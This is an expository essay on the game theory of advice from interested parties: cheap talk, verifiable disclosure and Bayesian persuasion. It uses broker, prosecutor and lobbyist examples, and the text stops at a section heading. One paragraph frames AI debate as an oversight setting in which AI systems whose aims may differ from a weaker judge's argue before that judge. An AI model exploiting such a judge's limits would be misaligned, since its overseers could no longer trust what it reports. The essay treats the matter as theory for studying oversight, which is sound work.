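# Influence without the final say: cheap talk, Bayesian persuasion and AI debate when interests diverge

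## How can someone influence a decision they do not make?

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that studies advice between parties who may want different things. The adviser usually knows more but has no authority over the decision, and the decision-maker must judge how much of the advice to believe. Examples include doctors advising patients, lobbyists advising legislators, and brokers advising private investors.

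On 30 June 2008, JPMorgan Chase issued two one-year bonds at the same price. Both were reverse convertibles, which pay fixed interest but repay the buyer in shares (here Microsoft's) if the share price ever falls below a trigger. The bonds had the same trigger and number of shares, and differed only in interest. One paid 11.25% and the other 9%, so no investor, whatever their taste for risk, had a reason to choose the 9% bond. *Brokers vs. Retail Investors* (Egan, 2014) found that clients bought more than ten times as much of the 9% bond. JPMorgan paid brokers a 3.09% commission for selling it and 2.15% for selling the better one.

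Egan's data for 2008 to 2012 include more than 100 such bonds, and where a better and a worse version were on sale together, clients bought 16% more of the worse one. In the published version of the study, *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019), the brokers' fee for the worse bond is typically twice the fee for the better one. Commissions are only part of the explanation, since a client who has never heard of the better bond cannot ask for it. In Egan's view, the main problem is the difficulty of searching, and brokers' incentives make it worse.

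In the theory, the broker is the sender, who has information and sends messages, and the client is the receiver, who hears the messages and acts. The client also holds the decision rights, the authority to make the final choice, so the broker can affect the purchase only through what he shows and tells her. The sender's bias is the distance between the action he wants and the action the receiver would want if she had the same information. A sender can be biased in this sense and still reason perfectly well. In this case, the client would have bought the 11.25% bond if she had seen both term sheets, but the broker earned more if she bought the other.

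### Three sources of disagreement

Sometimes the sender wants roughly what the receiver wants, only more of it. Suppose the best share of stocks in a client's savings depends on facts that her adviser knows better than she does. The adviser earns more on stocks, so he always wants that share to be ten percentage points higher. If 40% is best for her, he wants 50%; if 60% is best for her, he wants 70%. They disagree about the level, but both want more stocks when the facts favour stocks. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) started the modern literature with a model that covers such conflicts. *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the usual textbook form, in which θ stands for the facts, *a* for the action and *b* for the bias. The receiver's loss is (θ − *a*)², so her best action is θ. The sender's loss is (θ + *b* − *a*)², so his best action is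 θ + *b*.

Other senders want the same action whatever the facts. A salesman on commission wants the sale whether or not the product suits the buyer. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) use the example of a prosecutor who gains equally from convicting a guilty or an innocent defendant, and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Their interests therefore conflict only when the defendant is innocent, but the judge does not know whether he is. Financial advice can come close to this pattern. For an audit study, *The Market for Financial Advice*, trained auditors posed as clients and brought advisers portfolios, some in line with the advisers' financial interests and some against them. The advisers encouraged them to chase past returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees.

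The third source of disagreement is a difference in priors. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a state of the world before hearing a message. Two people who want the same thing from a decision can favour different actions because their priors differ. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, showed that this is enough to make an adviser strategic about what to find out and what to pass on. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, study the case where the disagreement is open, so each side knows the other's prior but keeps its own. Unlike a difference in aims, a pure difference of opinion would end with conclusive evidence. If adviser and client both learned for certain which fund was better, they would agree, whereas the commissioned salesman would still want his sale.

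### Bayes' rule and the discount on interested advice

A receiver who hears a message uses Bayes' rule to update her prior to a posterior, the probability she gives to the state after the message. Suppose 40 of 100 funds suit a client, but she cannot tell which. Her prior that any one fund suits her is 40%, and a fund is worth buying only if that probability is above one half.

Suppose first that her adviser has no stake in the matter and makes honest mistakes. He recommends 36 of the 40 suitable funds and 12 of the 60 unsuitable ones. A recommended fund is therefore one of 48, of which 36 suit her, and her posterior is 75%. In general form:

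$$P(\text{suitable}\mid\text{recommended}) = \frac{P(\text{recommended}\mid\text{suitable})\,P(\text{suitable})}{P(\text{recommended})} = \frac{0.9\times 0.4}{0.9\times 0.4+0.2\times 0.6} = 0.75$$

If the adviser instead earns a commission on every sale, he might recommend all 40 suitable funds and 48 of the unsuitable ones. The client would hear the same sentence as before, but her posterior would be 40/88, or about 45%, and she should not buy. The recommendation would be weaker evidence because she would so often hear it about unsuitable funds too.

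To do this calculation, the client has to know how the adviser behaves, and his behaviour depends on how she reacts. Game theorists handle this with the idea of an equilibrium, which consists of a strategy for each party such that neither could do better by changing only their own, and beliefs that follow from those strategies by Bayes' rule. In the example, it is not an equilibrium for the client to trust the adviser. If she bought whatever he recommended, he would recommend all 100 funds. A recommendation would then leave her at her prior of 40%, and she would do better to stop buying. It is an equilibrium for him to recommend every fund and for her to ignore him, because he cannot gain by changing what he says and she cannot gain by listening. This is called a babbling equilibrium, and Wolitzky notes that one exists in every cheap-talk game.

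A receiver who knows the sender's motives can discount his message without catching him in a lie, by asking what he would have said if the facts had been different. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, gives the example of stock analysts who tend to inflate their recommendations of companies for which their firms also do underwriting. In his model, exaggeration has a downside for the sender, but nearly every sender exaggerates anyway. The receiver discounts the claims accordingly and makes no systematic error. Senders keep exaggerating because a receiver who expects inflation would discount an accurate report too, and end up with an estimate below the truth.

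The bond buyers of 2008 don't fit this account well. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, required issuers to disclose the brokers' commissions, so clients could have found the brokers' motive, but they still bought large amounts of the worse bond. Equilibrium describes how a receiver acts when they know the sender's incentives and think them through. How closely real receivers match that description is an empirical question.

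### What the sender can do with a message

In the fund example, the adviser could say anything. This is one of several possible sets of rules, and much of the theory depends on which set applies.

Under cheap talk, messages have no direct effect on payoffs, are not binding and cannot be checked. The adviser can say "this fund suits you" about any fund, but he cannot prove it. This hurts him most when the claim is true, because an honest recommendation sounds the same as a dishonest one.

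Under verifiable disclosure, the adviser has documents, such as an audited fee schedule or a term sheet, that he can withhold but cannot forge. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the rule, which goes back to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, as an obligation to tell the truth but not necessarily the whole truth. A broker follows this rule if he shows a client the 9% bond, describes it accurately and never mentions the other. The client's defence is to be suspicious when a document is missing, since an adviser with good news would have been glad to show it.

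In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a rule for producing and reporting evidence before knowing the facts, and the receiver sees both the rule and the result. A fund company might commission an outside test of its fund, publish the protocol in advance and bind itself to publish the result. It can choose a lenient or coarse test, but it can't hide the outcome. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the real examples of drug companies, which must submit a trial's design to the American regulator beforehand, and schools that choose a coarse grading scale before they know how their students will do. As the school example shows, the sender may learn everything later, as long as the reporting rule is still binding.

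Researchers disagree about whether senders can commit themselves like this. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the assumption is strong but argue that it is weaker than it looks, because law, contracts, reputation or public registration often bind the sender. Wolitzky thinks the assumption is often inappropriate, and he attributes much of the current interest in other models of communication to this problem. They seem to disagree more about which real settings come close enough to the theory than about the theory itself.

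*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) fits all three kinds into one game. The sender first announces a reporting rule in public. He then learns the facts and may privately replace the rule with another. Finally, the receiver gets a message, which comes from the announced rule with probability ρ and from the private one otherwise. If ρ is 1, the announcement binds the sender completely and the game is Bayesian persuasion. If ρ is 0, the announcement does not bind him at all, and the game is cheap talk if he may misreport the facts and verifiable disclosure if he may only conceal them. Any adviser can therefore be classified by whether he can lie and whether he can change how he reports once he knows the facts. Real cases often fall in between. Kartik's analysts, for example, can lie but face a larger penalty for a larger lie, which places them between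 cheap talk and disclosure.

### Credibility and room for change

A message is more credible when the sender and the decision-maker agree, but it may then have nothing to change. In the savings example, suppose the client would put 50% into stocks on her own, which is her best guess given what she knows. The right figure for her is 60%, and the adviser, who has a bias of ten points, wants 70%. He would like to move her by twenty points. Ten of those are information, a change she would gladly make if she could see what he sees. The other ten are conflict, and she would refuse them. In the textbook notation, the move he wants is (θ − E[θ]) + *b*, where E[θ] is her expectation before the message. She hears a single recommendation and cannot separate the two parts, so her suspicion of his bias makes her doubt the information too.

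If the sender has no bias, the receiver has no reason to distrust him. Wolitzky explains that with common interests there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. How much the message changes the receiver's decision then depends entirely on how wrong she was. Advice works best when an adviser shares his client's aims and knows something that would surprise her, because he can then change her decision a great deal. If he shares both her aims and her opinion, she does the same thing whether he speaks or not.

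A sender who can commit faces the same limit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that he gains nothing if there is no information he would rather share than let the receiver take her default action. Their prosecutor, for example, gains nothing from an investigation if the judge would convict without one.

Differences of opinion can leave room for influence even where the receiver already leans the sender's way. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work as hard as possible on a new project, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from it. The benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician expects 1.1 on average, the bureaucrat expects 1.7, and each knows the other's opinion. She thinks the full truth would probably lower his effort, but she can gain by committing to a pilot test that reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, his effort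 drops to 1.5. If it is not, he rules out the middle value and his effort rises to about 1.83. He thinks the rise is 60% likely, so he expects his effort to average 1.7, the same as without the test. She thinks it is 90% likely, so she expects an average of 1.8, a gain that comes entirely from their disagreement about the odds.

A decision maker may have reasons to want an adviser who disagrees with her. Che and Kartik describe one choosing among advisers who share her aims but not her opinions. An adviser whose opinion is further from hers will work harder to find evidence but will report it more selectively.

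AI debate, a proposed method of overseeing AI systems, has the same structure. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The systems have the information, but the judge makes the decision, so the judge, like the client, must learn from parties whose aims may differ from the judge's own.

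## How much can an adviser convey when lying costs nothing?

In many cheap-talk games, an adviser and his client can do better than babbling, and how much better depends on how far apart their aims are. Crawford and Sobel worked out this relation in a general model. Many applications use its simplest case, which can be solved with school algebra.

In the savings example, the client's loss is again (θ − *a*)² and the adviser's is (θ + *b* − *a*)². The best share of stocks, θ, lies between 0 and 1. The adviser knows θ, the client considers every value equally likely, and both know his bias *b*. Without advice she picks 0.5, and her expected loss is the variance of θ, 1/12 or about 0.0833. Squared losses keep the algebra short and have some basis in finance. *The Economics of Advice* (2011) derives preferences of this kind from the portfolio problem of an investor who cares about the mean and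 variance of her return and consults an informed adviser.

### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose the adviser's bias *b* is five percentage points, and the client believes that he reports the right share, θ, exactly. When θ is 60%, he wants her to hold 65%, so he will say 65%. If she learns to subtract five points, he will say 70%. He can offset any fixed correction by adding it to his report. More generally, if each message revealed θ exactly, an adviser who saw θ would do better to send the message for θ + *b*.

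This argument works only if the adviser can tell small lies. Wolitzky gives an example in which θ can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If the bias is 3/16, an adviser who sees 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the client's action then misses the adviser's ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. If the bias is below 1/8, the same lie moves the action further from the adviser's ideal than the truth would, and full honesty is an equilibrium. The smallest available lie shrinks as the possible values get closer together, and on a continuous scale full honesty is not an equilibrium for any nonzero bias.

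### Why vague messages can be credible

The adviser can be credible by being less precise. Suppose he says only which of several intervals θ lies in, and the client chooses the midpoint of that interval. He can't raise her choice by just five points, because a lie would move it at least as far as the next midpoint. That may be further than he wants her to go, in which case the lie is no use to him.

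Call the boundaries between intervals cut-points and number them θ₁, θ₂ and so on, with θ₀ = 0 and the last one equal to 1. An adviser who sees exactly θₙ has to be indifferent between the message for the interval below and the message for the interval above. If he strictly preferred the upper message, so would an adviser who saw a slightly lower value, and that adviser would exaggerate. At θₙ he wants the action θₙ + *b*, so he is indifferent when this lies halfway between the two midpoints:

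$$\theta_n + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\theta_{n-1}+\theta_n}{2}+\frac{\theta_n+\theta_{n+1}}{2}\right)$$

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

$$\theta_{n+1}-\theta_n = (\theta_n-\theta_{n-1}) + 4b$$

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4*b*. The adviser is tempted to claim high values, so messages about high values have to be vaguer. He can be fairly precise when he advises holding few stocks, because that advice goes against his interest.

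Because the intervals grow, only a limited number fit. If the lowest has length *x*, the lengths of *N* intervals add up to *Nx* + 4*b*(1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)), or *Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. So *x* can be positive only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. When the bias is 1/4 or more, not even two intervals fit, so the only equilibrium is babbling.

A cleverer code would not convey more, because every equilibrium of the model has this interval form. For any two actions that the client sometimes chooses in equilibrium, the adviser is indifferent between them at some value of θ. He prefers the lower action below that value and the higher action above it, so each action has its own interval of the scale. At the value where he is indifferent, the client's best action lies between the two, and the adviser's ideal, which is *b* higher, lies exactly halfway between them. The two actions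 must therefore be at least 2*b* apart, so only a limited number fit between 0 and 1.

### A bias of five points

With *b* = 1/20, the quantity 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the adviser and client can use at most three. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or 0.133, and the others have lengths 0.333 and 0.533, which puts the cut-points at 0.133 and 0.467. In effect, the adviser can say "few stocks", "some stocks" or "a lot of stocks", and the client responds by holding 6.7%, 30% or 73.3% in stocks.

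Suppose an adviser sees that the right figure is 12% but wants the decision-maker to settle on 17%. Saying "few" would leave her about ten points below 17%, while saying "some" would put her thirteen points above it. He says "few", which is true, because it brings her closer to the figure he wants.

The client's remaining loss comes from not knowing where in the interval θ lies. Within an interval of length *L* the variance is *L*²/12, and θ falls in that interval with probability *L*, so her expected loss is

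$$\frac{0.133^3+0.333^3+0.533^3}{12}\approx 0.0159$$

Three vague phrases remove about four fifths of the 0.0833 she would lose without advice. The same calculation for other biases gives:

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Client's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.0833 |

When the bias rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the number of intervals stays at two, but the loss doubles. The cut-point falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so the client hears "a lot" nine times out of ten and learns little from it. In *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) states the general rule that, for a fixed number of intervals, a larger bias makes both parties worse off.

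The client's action matches her own ideal on average, given what she has heard, so it falls short of the adviser's ideal by an average of *b*. This makes his expected loss equal to hers plus *b*². Before he learns θ, he therefore ranks the equilibria as she does and prefers the most informative. With a bias of 0.05, his expected loss is 0.0184 in the three-interval equilibrium and 0.0858 under babbling. It would fall to 0.0025 if he could bind himself to report θ exactly, but under cheap talk he cannot, and once he knows θ he would rather exaggerate.

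### Several equilibria and how to choose among them

When three intervals are possible, so are two, and so is one, which is babbling. In the example, the client's expected loss is 0.0159 with three intervals, 0.0233 with two and 0.0833 with one. Crawford and Sobel showed that every number of intervals up to the maximum is also possible in their general model. Wolitzky notes that their original proof contains an error, which Kandori and Kono corrected in 2019. In the uniform case, the result follows directly from the condition on 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*.

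Economists who apply the model usually assume that people reach the most informative equilibrium, because both parties prefer it before the adviser learns θ. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) find this reason weak in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, because the adviser speaks after learning θ, when he may prefer another equilibrium. If he sees 45%, he wants the client to hold 50%, which she does if she ignores him. In the three-interval equilibrium, his honest message gets her to hold only 30%. They point out that whenever there are several equilibria, babbling is ideal for the adviser at some value of θ.

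The usual tools for discarding implausible equilibria don't help either. They restrict what a receiver can believe after a message that nobody was supposed to send. In cheap talk, a babbling adviser can use every message at random, so no message is unexpected. A criterion that Joseph Farrell designed for cheap talk is too strict, since in the uniform case it rejects every equilibrium whenever there is more than one.

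Chen and colleagues propose a condition they call "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium meets it if an adviser who sees the lowest possible value would do no better by proving that value to the client. In the example, an adviser who sees 0 wants the client to hold 5%. If he could prove that θ is 0, she would hold nothing, five points below his ideal. She holds 50% under babbling and 20% with two intervals, so in both cases he would rather have the proof. With three intervals she holds 6.7%, less than two points from his ideal, so he prefers the equilibrium. Only the three-interval equilibrium meets the condition. In the uniform case, the condition fails exactly when the lowest interval is longer than 4*b*, which is also exactly when there is room for one more interval.

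Evidence that an adviser's value is no higher than he claims should be easy to get, since advisers are tempted to overstate it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a committee that wants the public to think it deliberated for a long time. Its members can stay in a closed room after they have finished, so their announcement proves only that they deliberated no longer than the time they spent there. If advisers have evidence of this kind, equilibria that violate the condition break down. Evidence that an adviser's value is at least as high as he claims would change the game much more. An adviser with the highest value would prove it, then the one with the next highest would, and so on until everyone had revealed everything.

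Two further arguments start from small departures from pure cheap talk. In the first, there is a slight chance that the adviser is honest and a slight chance that the client believes whatever he says. In the second, lying slightly lowers the adviser's payoff. Chen and colleagues show that as these departures shrink to nothing, the equilibria approach ones that satisfy their condition, provided that an adviser with a higher value never makes a lower claim. The second argument also requires that the client never respond to a higher claim with a lower action. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, also assume that both sides use language in this ordered way. They find that, under a standard regularity condition, only one equilibrium survives when players discard dominated strategies, and that players who keep adjusting to each other converge on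 it.

The case for expecting informative advice therefore depends on assuming that the client and her adviser understand words in their ordinary sense, so that "a lot" means more than "some". That assumption seems fair, but without it little in the theory rules out babbling, in which the adviser's messages carry no information and the client ignores them.

### When lying has a cost

In pure cheap talk, the choice of words doesn't matter. The adviser's three messages could be "few", "some" and "a lot", or three colours, as long as the client knows the code. The model therefore cannot explain why advisers exaggerate, because when lying has no penalty, messages have no literal meaning to exaggerate from. Kartik's model explains exaggeration by assuming that larger lies leave the adviser worse off, perhaps because of audits, the time it takes to doctor a set of accounts, or a dislike of lying.

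When lying carries a cost, Kartik finds that senders with low values reveal them exactly, because they overstate by an amount the receiver can work back from. Senders with high values cannot all do this because the scale ends. For example, if everyone adds about two points on a scale of one to ten, senders whose true figures are eight, nine and ten will all say ten, and the receiver cannot tell them apart. Some bunching remains however high the cost, though reports approach the truth as the cost grows very large. As the cost falls towards zero, the exaggeration becomes extreme and more and more senders bunch together.

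Even moderate lying costs can matter substantially. Under pure cheap talk, a receiver with a mildly biased adviser does better to let him decide than to listen to his advice and decide herself. In Kartik's main example, listening can be better however biased the adviser is, if lying is costly enough.

### Senders who want the same thing whatever the facts

An adviser with a five-point bias still wants a cautious client to hold few stocks, but a salesman on commission may want every client to buy. If the salesman has one product and knows only how good it is, cheap talk conveys nothing, as with the 100 funds.

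*Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) showed that a seller with two products can credibly say which one is better, since praising one implicitly criticizes the other. In an example from Wolitzky, the buyer's value for each product and her value from not buying are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which product she buys. If he says nothing, she expects each product to be worth 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If he names the better one, she expects it to be worth 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3, so both of them gain.

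Chakraborty and Harbaugh's result also covers senders who care more about one subject than another. For example, suppose a news network knows how serious two political scandals are. It gains viewers by making either look worse, but gains four times as much from the first. If it named the worse scandal, it would have a reason to name the first every time. The network could instead draw the line between its two messages so that naming the first is weak evidence and naming the second is strong evidence. To prove that a suitable line exists, Chakraborty and Harbaugh imagine rotating it through half a turn. This swaps the two messages, so any advantage that one had at the start belongs to the other at the end. At some angle in between, neither message has an advantage and the network has no reason to lie.

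In a simpler example, exactly one of two products, A and B, suits a buyer, each with probability 1/2. The suitable product is worth 1 to her, the other is worth nothing, and walking away is worth 0.6. Without advice she walks away, since a guess is worth only 0.5. If the seller earns the same commission on both products, honest advice is an equilibrium. She buys what he recommends, and he gains nothing by misleading her.

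Now suppose A pays the adviser a commission of 1 and B pays 0.5. If the buyer always followed his advice, the adviser would always say "A", and his advice would be worthless. But in one equilibrium, he always recommends A when A suits her, and recommends A two thirds of the time when B suits her. Out of 60 buyers, 30 suited to A and 30 to B, 50 hear "A", which is right for 30 of them, and 10 hear "B", which is right for all of them.

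A buyer who hears "A" therefore believes A has a 60% chance of suiting her. Buying A is then worth 0.6 to her, the same as walking away, so she is willing to do either. In equilibrium, she buys half the time when she hears "A". The seller earns 1 when she buys A, so saying "A" earns him 0.5 on average. Saying "B" always earns him 0.5, so he has no reason to change what he does.

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, use an example with the same structure, in which a think tank with a favourite reform advises a lawmaker. They explain that the sender gains credibility by degrading information that serves his interests. The message he is tempted to send becomes less informative, and the receiver acts on it less often, until he is no longer tempted to send it.

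In this equilibrium the advice does the buyer little good. On average she gets 0.667, compared with 0.6 without advice and 1 with honest advice. The seller earns 30 from the 60 buyers, and would earn 45 if he could make them trust him and always told the truth. Narrowing the gap between the commissions does not help the buyer. The seller says "A" in two thirds of the cases where B suits her, and that share depends only on her value from walking away. The commissions determine how often she follows "A". If B paid 0.99, she would follow "A" 99% of the time but still average 0.667.

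That result assumes the seller cares only about his commission. If a well-matched sale were worth another 0.02 to him, perhaps because the buyer might come back, honest advice would again be an equilibrium with commissions of 1 and 0.99, but not with commissions of 1 and 0.5.

Lipnowski and Ravid find a similar pattern for a broker whose fee is proportional to the volume his client trades. If her current holding is right on average, then in the equilibrium that is best for both, the broker says only whether she should hold more or less than a certain amount. That amount doesn't depend on the fee, so a lower fee gives her the same information for less money.

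An adviser who earns the same commission on every option may still give dishonest advice when the options look different at the outset. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who agrees with the decision maker about the projects but ignores the value she gets from rejecting them all. When that value is moderate, he favours projects she is more likely to accept, even if another would be better for both of them.

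These equilibria need the sender to be exactly indifferent between his messages, and some economists doubt that they would survive small changes to the model. Wolitzky objects that the seller chooses his words according to which product suits the buyer, even though he doesn't care about that. If he had even a slight private reason to prefer one message, that reason should determine what he says. In *Robust equilibria in binary cheap-talk games* (2023), Steg, Garashli and colleagues examined games with two possible states in which the sender does care slightly about the facts. Most of the informative equilibria disappear, but at least one of those that are best for the sender survives a range of such changes. The two-product equilibrium can survive this kind of change. If a suitable sale is worth an extra 0.02 to the seller, the only adjustment needed is that the buyer follows "A" 52% of the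 time instead of 50%.

Uncertainty about the sender's motives is a more serious problem. According to Steg and colleagues, Diehl and Kuzmics showed in 2021 that none of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's informative equilibria survives it. Chakraborty and Harbaugh had argued that communication survives if the sender probably has the motives the receiver expects, or if he has only a few possible motives and has information on more subjects than that. The disagreement seems to be about how much the receiver knows. A buyer who has looked up the commissions can adjust for them, but one who doesn't know which product earns the higher commission is much worse off.

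### Repeated advice

All of this concerns a single conversation. A client who sees her adviser every year can check his past advice against the results and threaten never to listen again if he lies. In theory, that threat is enough to keep him completely honest, even though she uses everything he tells her only for her own benefit.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt that she would carry it out. Babbling hurts both client and adviser, so after a lie both would want to forget it and start again, and an adviser who expects this has less to fear from lying. The paper proves that if the two can always renegotiate in this way, the client cannot get close to her best possible outcome, but they can sustain a compromise. When 60% is right and the adviser wants 65%, he might tell her the truth and she would hold perhaps 62%, or he might exaggerate a little and she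 would act as if she believed him, although she knows better.

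## What does an adviser gain by committing in advance to how evidence is produced?

The adviser in the savings example would gain if he could commit to honest reports, because his client would then believe them. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender can make such a commitment and choose its terms. He often does best by committing to reveal only part of the truth, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of the prosecutor and the judge.

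### The prosecutor's best investigation

Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor and the judge both know this, but neither knows which 30. The judge considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result of the investigation.

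Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. After a perfect one, she convicts 30. The prosecutor can do better with a test that errs in only one direction. It should return "guilty" for every guilty defendant, since missing one would lose a conviction and also make the result "guilty" less convincing. Let *q* be the share of innocent defendants for whom it returns "guilty" as well. The judge's posterior after that result is

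$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{result "guilty"}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7q}$$

This probability is at least one half when *q* is at most 3/7. The prosecutor wants *q* as high as possible, so he chooses 3/7, and the test returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts these 60 people, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to maximize convictions.

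A crude forensic test can work like this. If the culprit left blood of a type that three in seven people share, a blood-type test will match every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. This prosecutor would choose the blood-type test over a DNA test.

At a posterior of exactly 50%, the judge is indifferent, and the model assumes that she convicts. This assumption matters little because if the test flagged 29 innocent defendants instead of 30, her posterior would be just under 51% and she would strictly prefer to convict.

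The investigation doesn't help the judge. Without it, she is right about the 70 innocent defendants and wrong about the 30 guilty ones. With it, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 whom the test clears, but wrong about the other 30, who are innocent. She makes 70 correct decisions either way. She does learn that 40 people are certainly innocent, but she would have acquitted them anyway.

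A stricter judge would get better evidence. If she convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 90%, the test could flag just over three innocent defendants alongside the 30 guilty ones, and about 33 people in 100 would go to prison. If 40% were enough for her, it could flag 45 innocent defendants, and she would convict 75. Under cheap talk, the client learned less when the adviser's bias was larger, whereas here a judge who is harder to satisfy learns more. By her own standards she still gains nothing, because she is again indifferent between convicting and acquitting the people she convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that, in general, bringing the two parties' preferences closer can make the sender's best investigation either more or less informative.

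### Posteriors must average to the prior

The prosecutor can't raise the judge's belief in guilt on average. She ends up at 50% for 60 defendants and at zero for 40, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 is 0.3, her prior. The same is true of any investigation, provided that the receiver uses Bayes' rule. If she expected a report to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already. With μ₀ for the prior and τ(μ) for the probability of ending at posterior μ, the condition is

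$$\sum_{\mu}\tau(\mu)\,\mu = \mu_0$$

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some investigation produces it, so the sender can choose the posteriors he wants and work backwards to the investigation. In the example, the prior chance of innocence is 70%, and the result "guilty" comes up 60% of the time and leaves a 50% chance of innocence. An innocent defendant must therefore get that result with probability 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7, which is 3/7.

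The prosecutor gains even though the judge's average belief in guilt stays at 30%, because her decision changes only when her belief about a defendant reaches 50%. He loses nothing when that belief falls to zero, since she would have acquitted at 30% anyway. Each such fall allows her belief about another defendant to rise, and he needs it to reach only 50%.

### Concavification

A graph can give the same solution. The horizontal axis shows the judge's belief in guilt, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's payoff, counting a conviction as 1. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher.

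An investigation that leads to one of two beliefs can be drawn as a straight line joining the points for those beliefs on this graph. The prosecutor's average payoff is the line's height at the prior, 0.3. A perfect investigation joins belief 0, where he gets 0, to belief 1, where he gets 1, so his average payoff is 0.3. Joining beliefs 0.1 and 0.5 gives him 0.5. Joining 0 and 0.5 gives him 0.6, which is the highest average payoff any such line can give.

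Finding the highest line for every prior gives a second graph, which rises from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays flat. It is the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upwards) that is nowhere below the original. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who used the method earlier to study repeated games, called this curve the concavification. Its height at the prior is the most the sender can get, and its height above the original graph there is his gain from persuasion.

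In the example, that distance is greatest just below the threshold. If the prior is 49%, the prosecutor can get convictions in 98% of cases instead of none. He therefore gains most when the judge is already close to convicting. At 50% the gain disappears, since the judge convicts anyway. The calculation assumes that the prosecutor and judge share a prior and that nobody else, such as a defence lawyer, produces evidence.

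### When the sender reveals everything, something or nothing

If the graph of the sender's payoff bends upwards all the way, the highest line joins its ends, and he reveals everything. If it bends downwards all the way, every line lies below it and he reveals nothing. The prosecutor's graph does neither, and he reveals part of the truth.

Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist who can fund a study for a politician. She sets policy at her best estimate of the level that fits the facts. When that level is one point higher, the lobbyist wants policy to be α points higher, where α is between 0 and 1. A conclusive study would lead her to raise policy by the full point, which is 1 − α more than he wants. Without a study, she would not raise it at all, which is α less than he wants. He therefore funds a conclusive study if α is above one half, and no study if it is below.

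The lobbyist's choice of what to reveal doesn't depend on how extreme his favourite policy is, because the average policy is the same whatever he reveals. For the same reason, the size of the savings adviser's bias doesn't affect his choice. He would commit to complete honesty because he always wants the client's share of stocks to rise one for one with the right figure. With a bias of 25 points, commitment would let him convey everything, whereas cheap talk conveys nothing.

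The lobbying result doesn't fit the evidence very well. Industry-funded studies often favour the industry, whereas the lobbyist in the model funds a conclusive study or none. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest this may be because the intended readers are not fully rational, lobbyists can distort results afterwards, or real payoffs differ from those in the model.

The product trial example is closer to the prosecutor's case. A seller does best with a trial that divides customers into those who are sure the product is not for them and those who are just keen enough to buy. A car salesman might tell some customers that a model is wrong for them, which makes the others more willing to pay. The buyers, like the judge, end up no better off than if they had learned nothing.

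### The same prosecutor without commitment

Suppose instead that the prosecutor knows who is guilty and just sends the judge a message. If one message gave him a better chance of conviction than another, he would use it for every defendant, so every message he uses must lead to the same chance of conviction. Her beliefs after the messages still average 30%, so after at least one message her belief is 30% or lower and she acquits. She must then acquit after all of them, and cheap talk gains him nothing. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) describes the difference on the graph: a sender with commitment can join points with any straight line, but under cheap talk the line must be flat.

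Under verifiable disclosure, if proof is available in every case, the prosecutor will show it whenever the defendant is guilty. The judge will therefore take silence as a sign of innocence and decide every case correctly.

| What the prosecutor can do | Convictions per 100 | Judge's correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Say anything (cheap talk) | 0 | 70 |
| Withhold proof but not forge it (verifiable disclosure) | 30 | 100 |
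| Commit to an investigation (Bayesian persuasion) | 60 | 70 |

Commitment therefore gives the receiver more information if the sender could otherwise lie, and less if he could otherwise only withhold information. Fréchette and colleagues tested this prediction in the laboratory. The judge benefits far more from the ability to check documents than from the prosecutor's ability to commit.

### Who can commit, and to what

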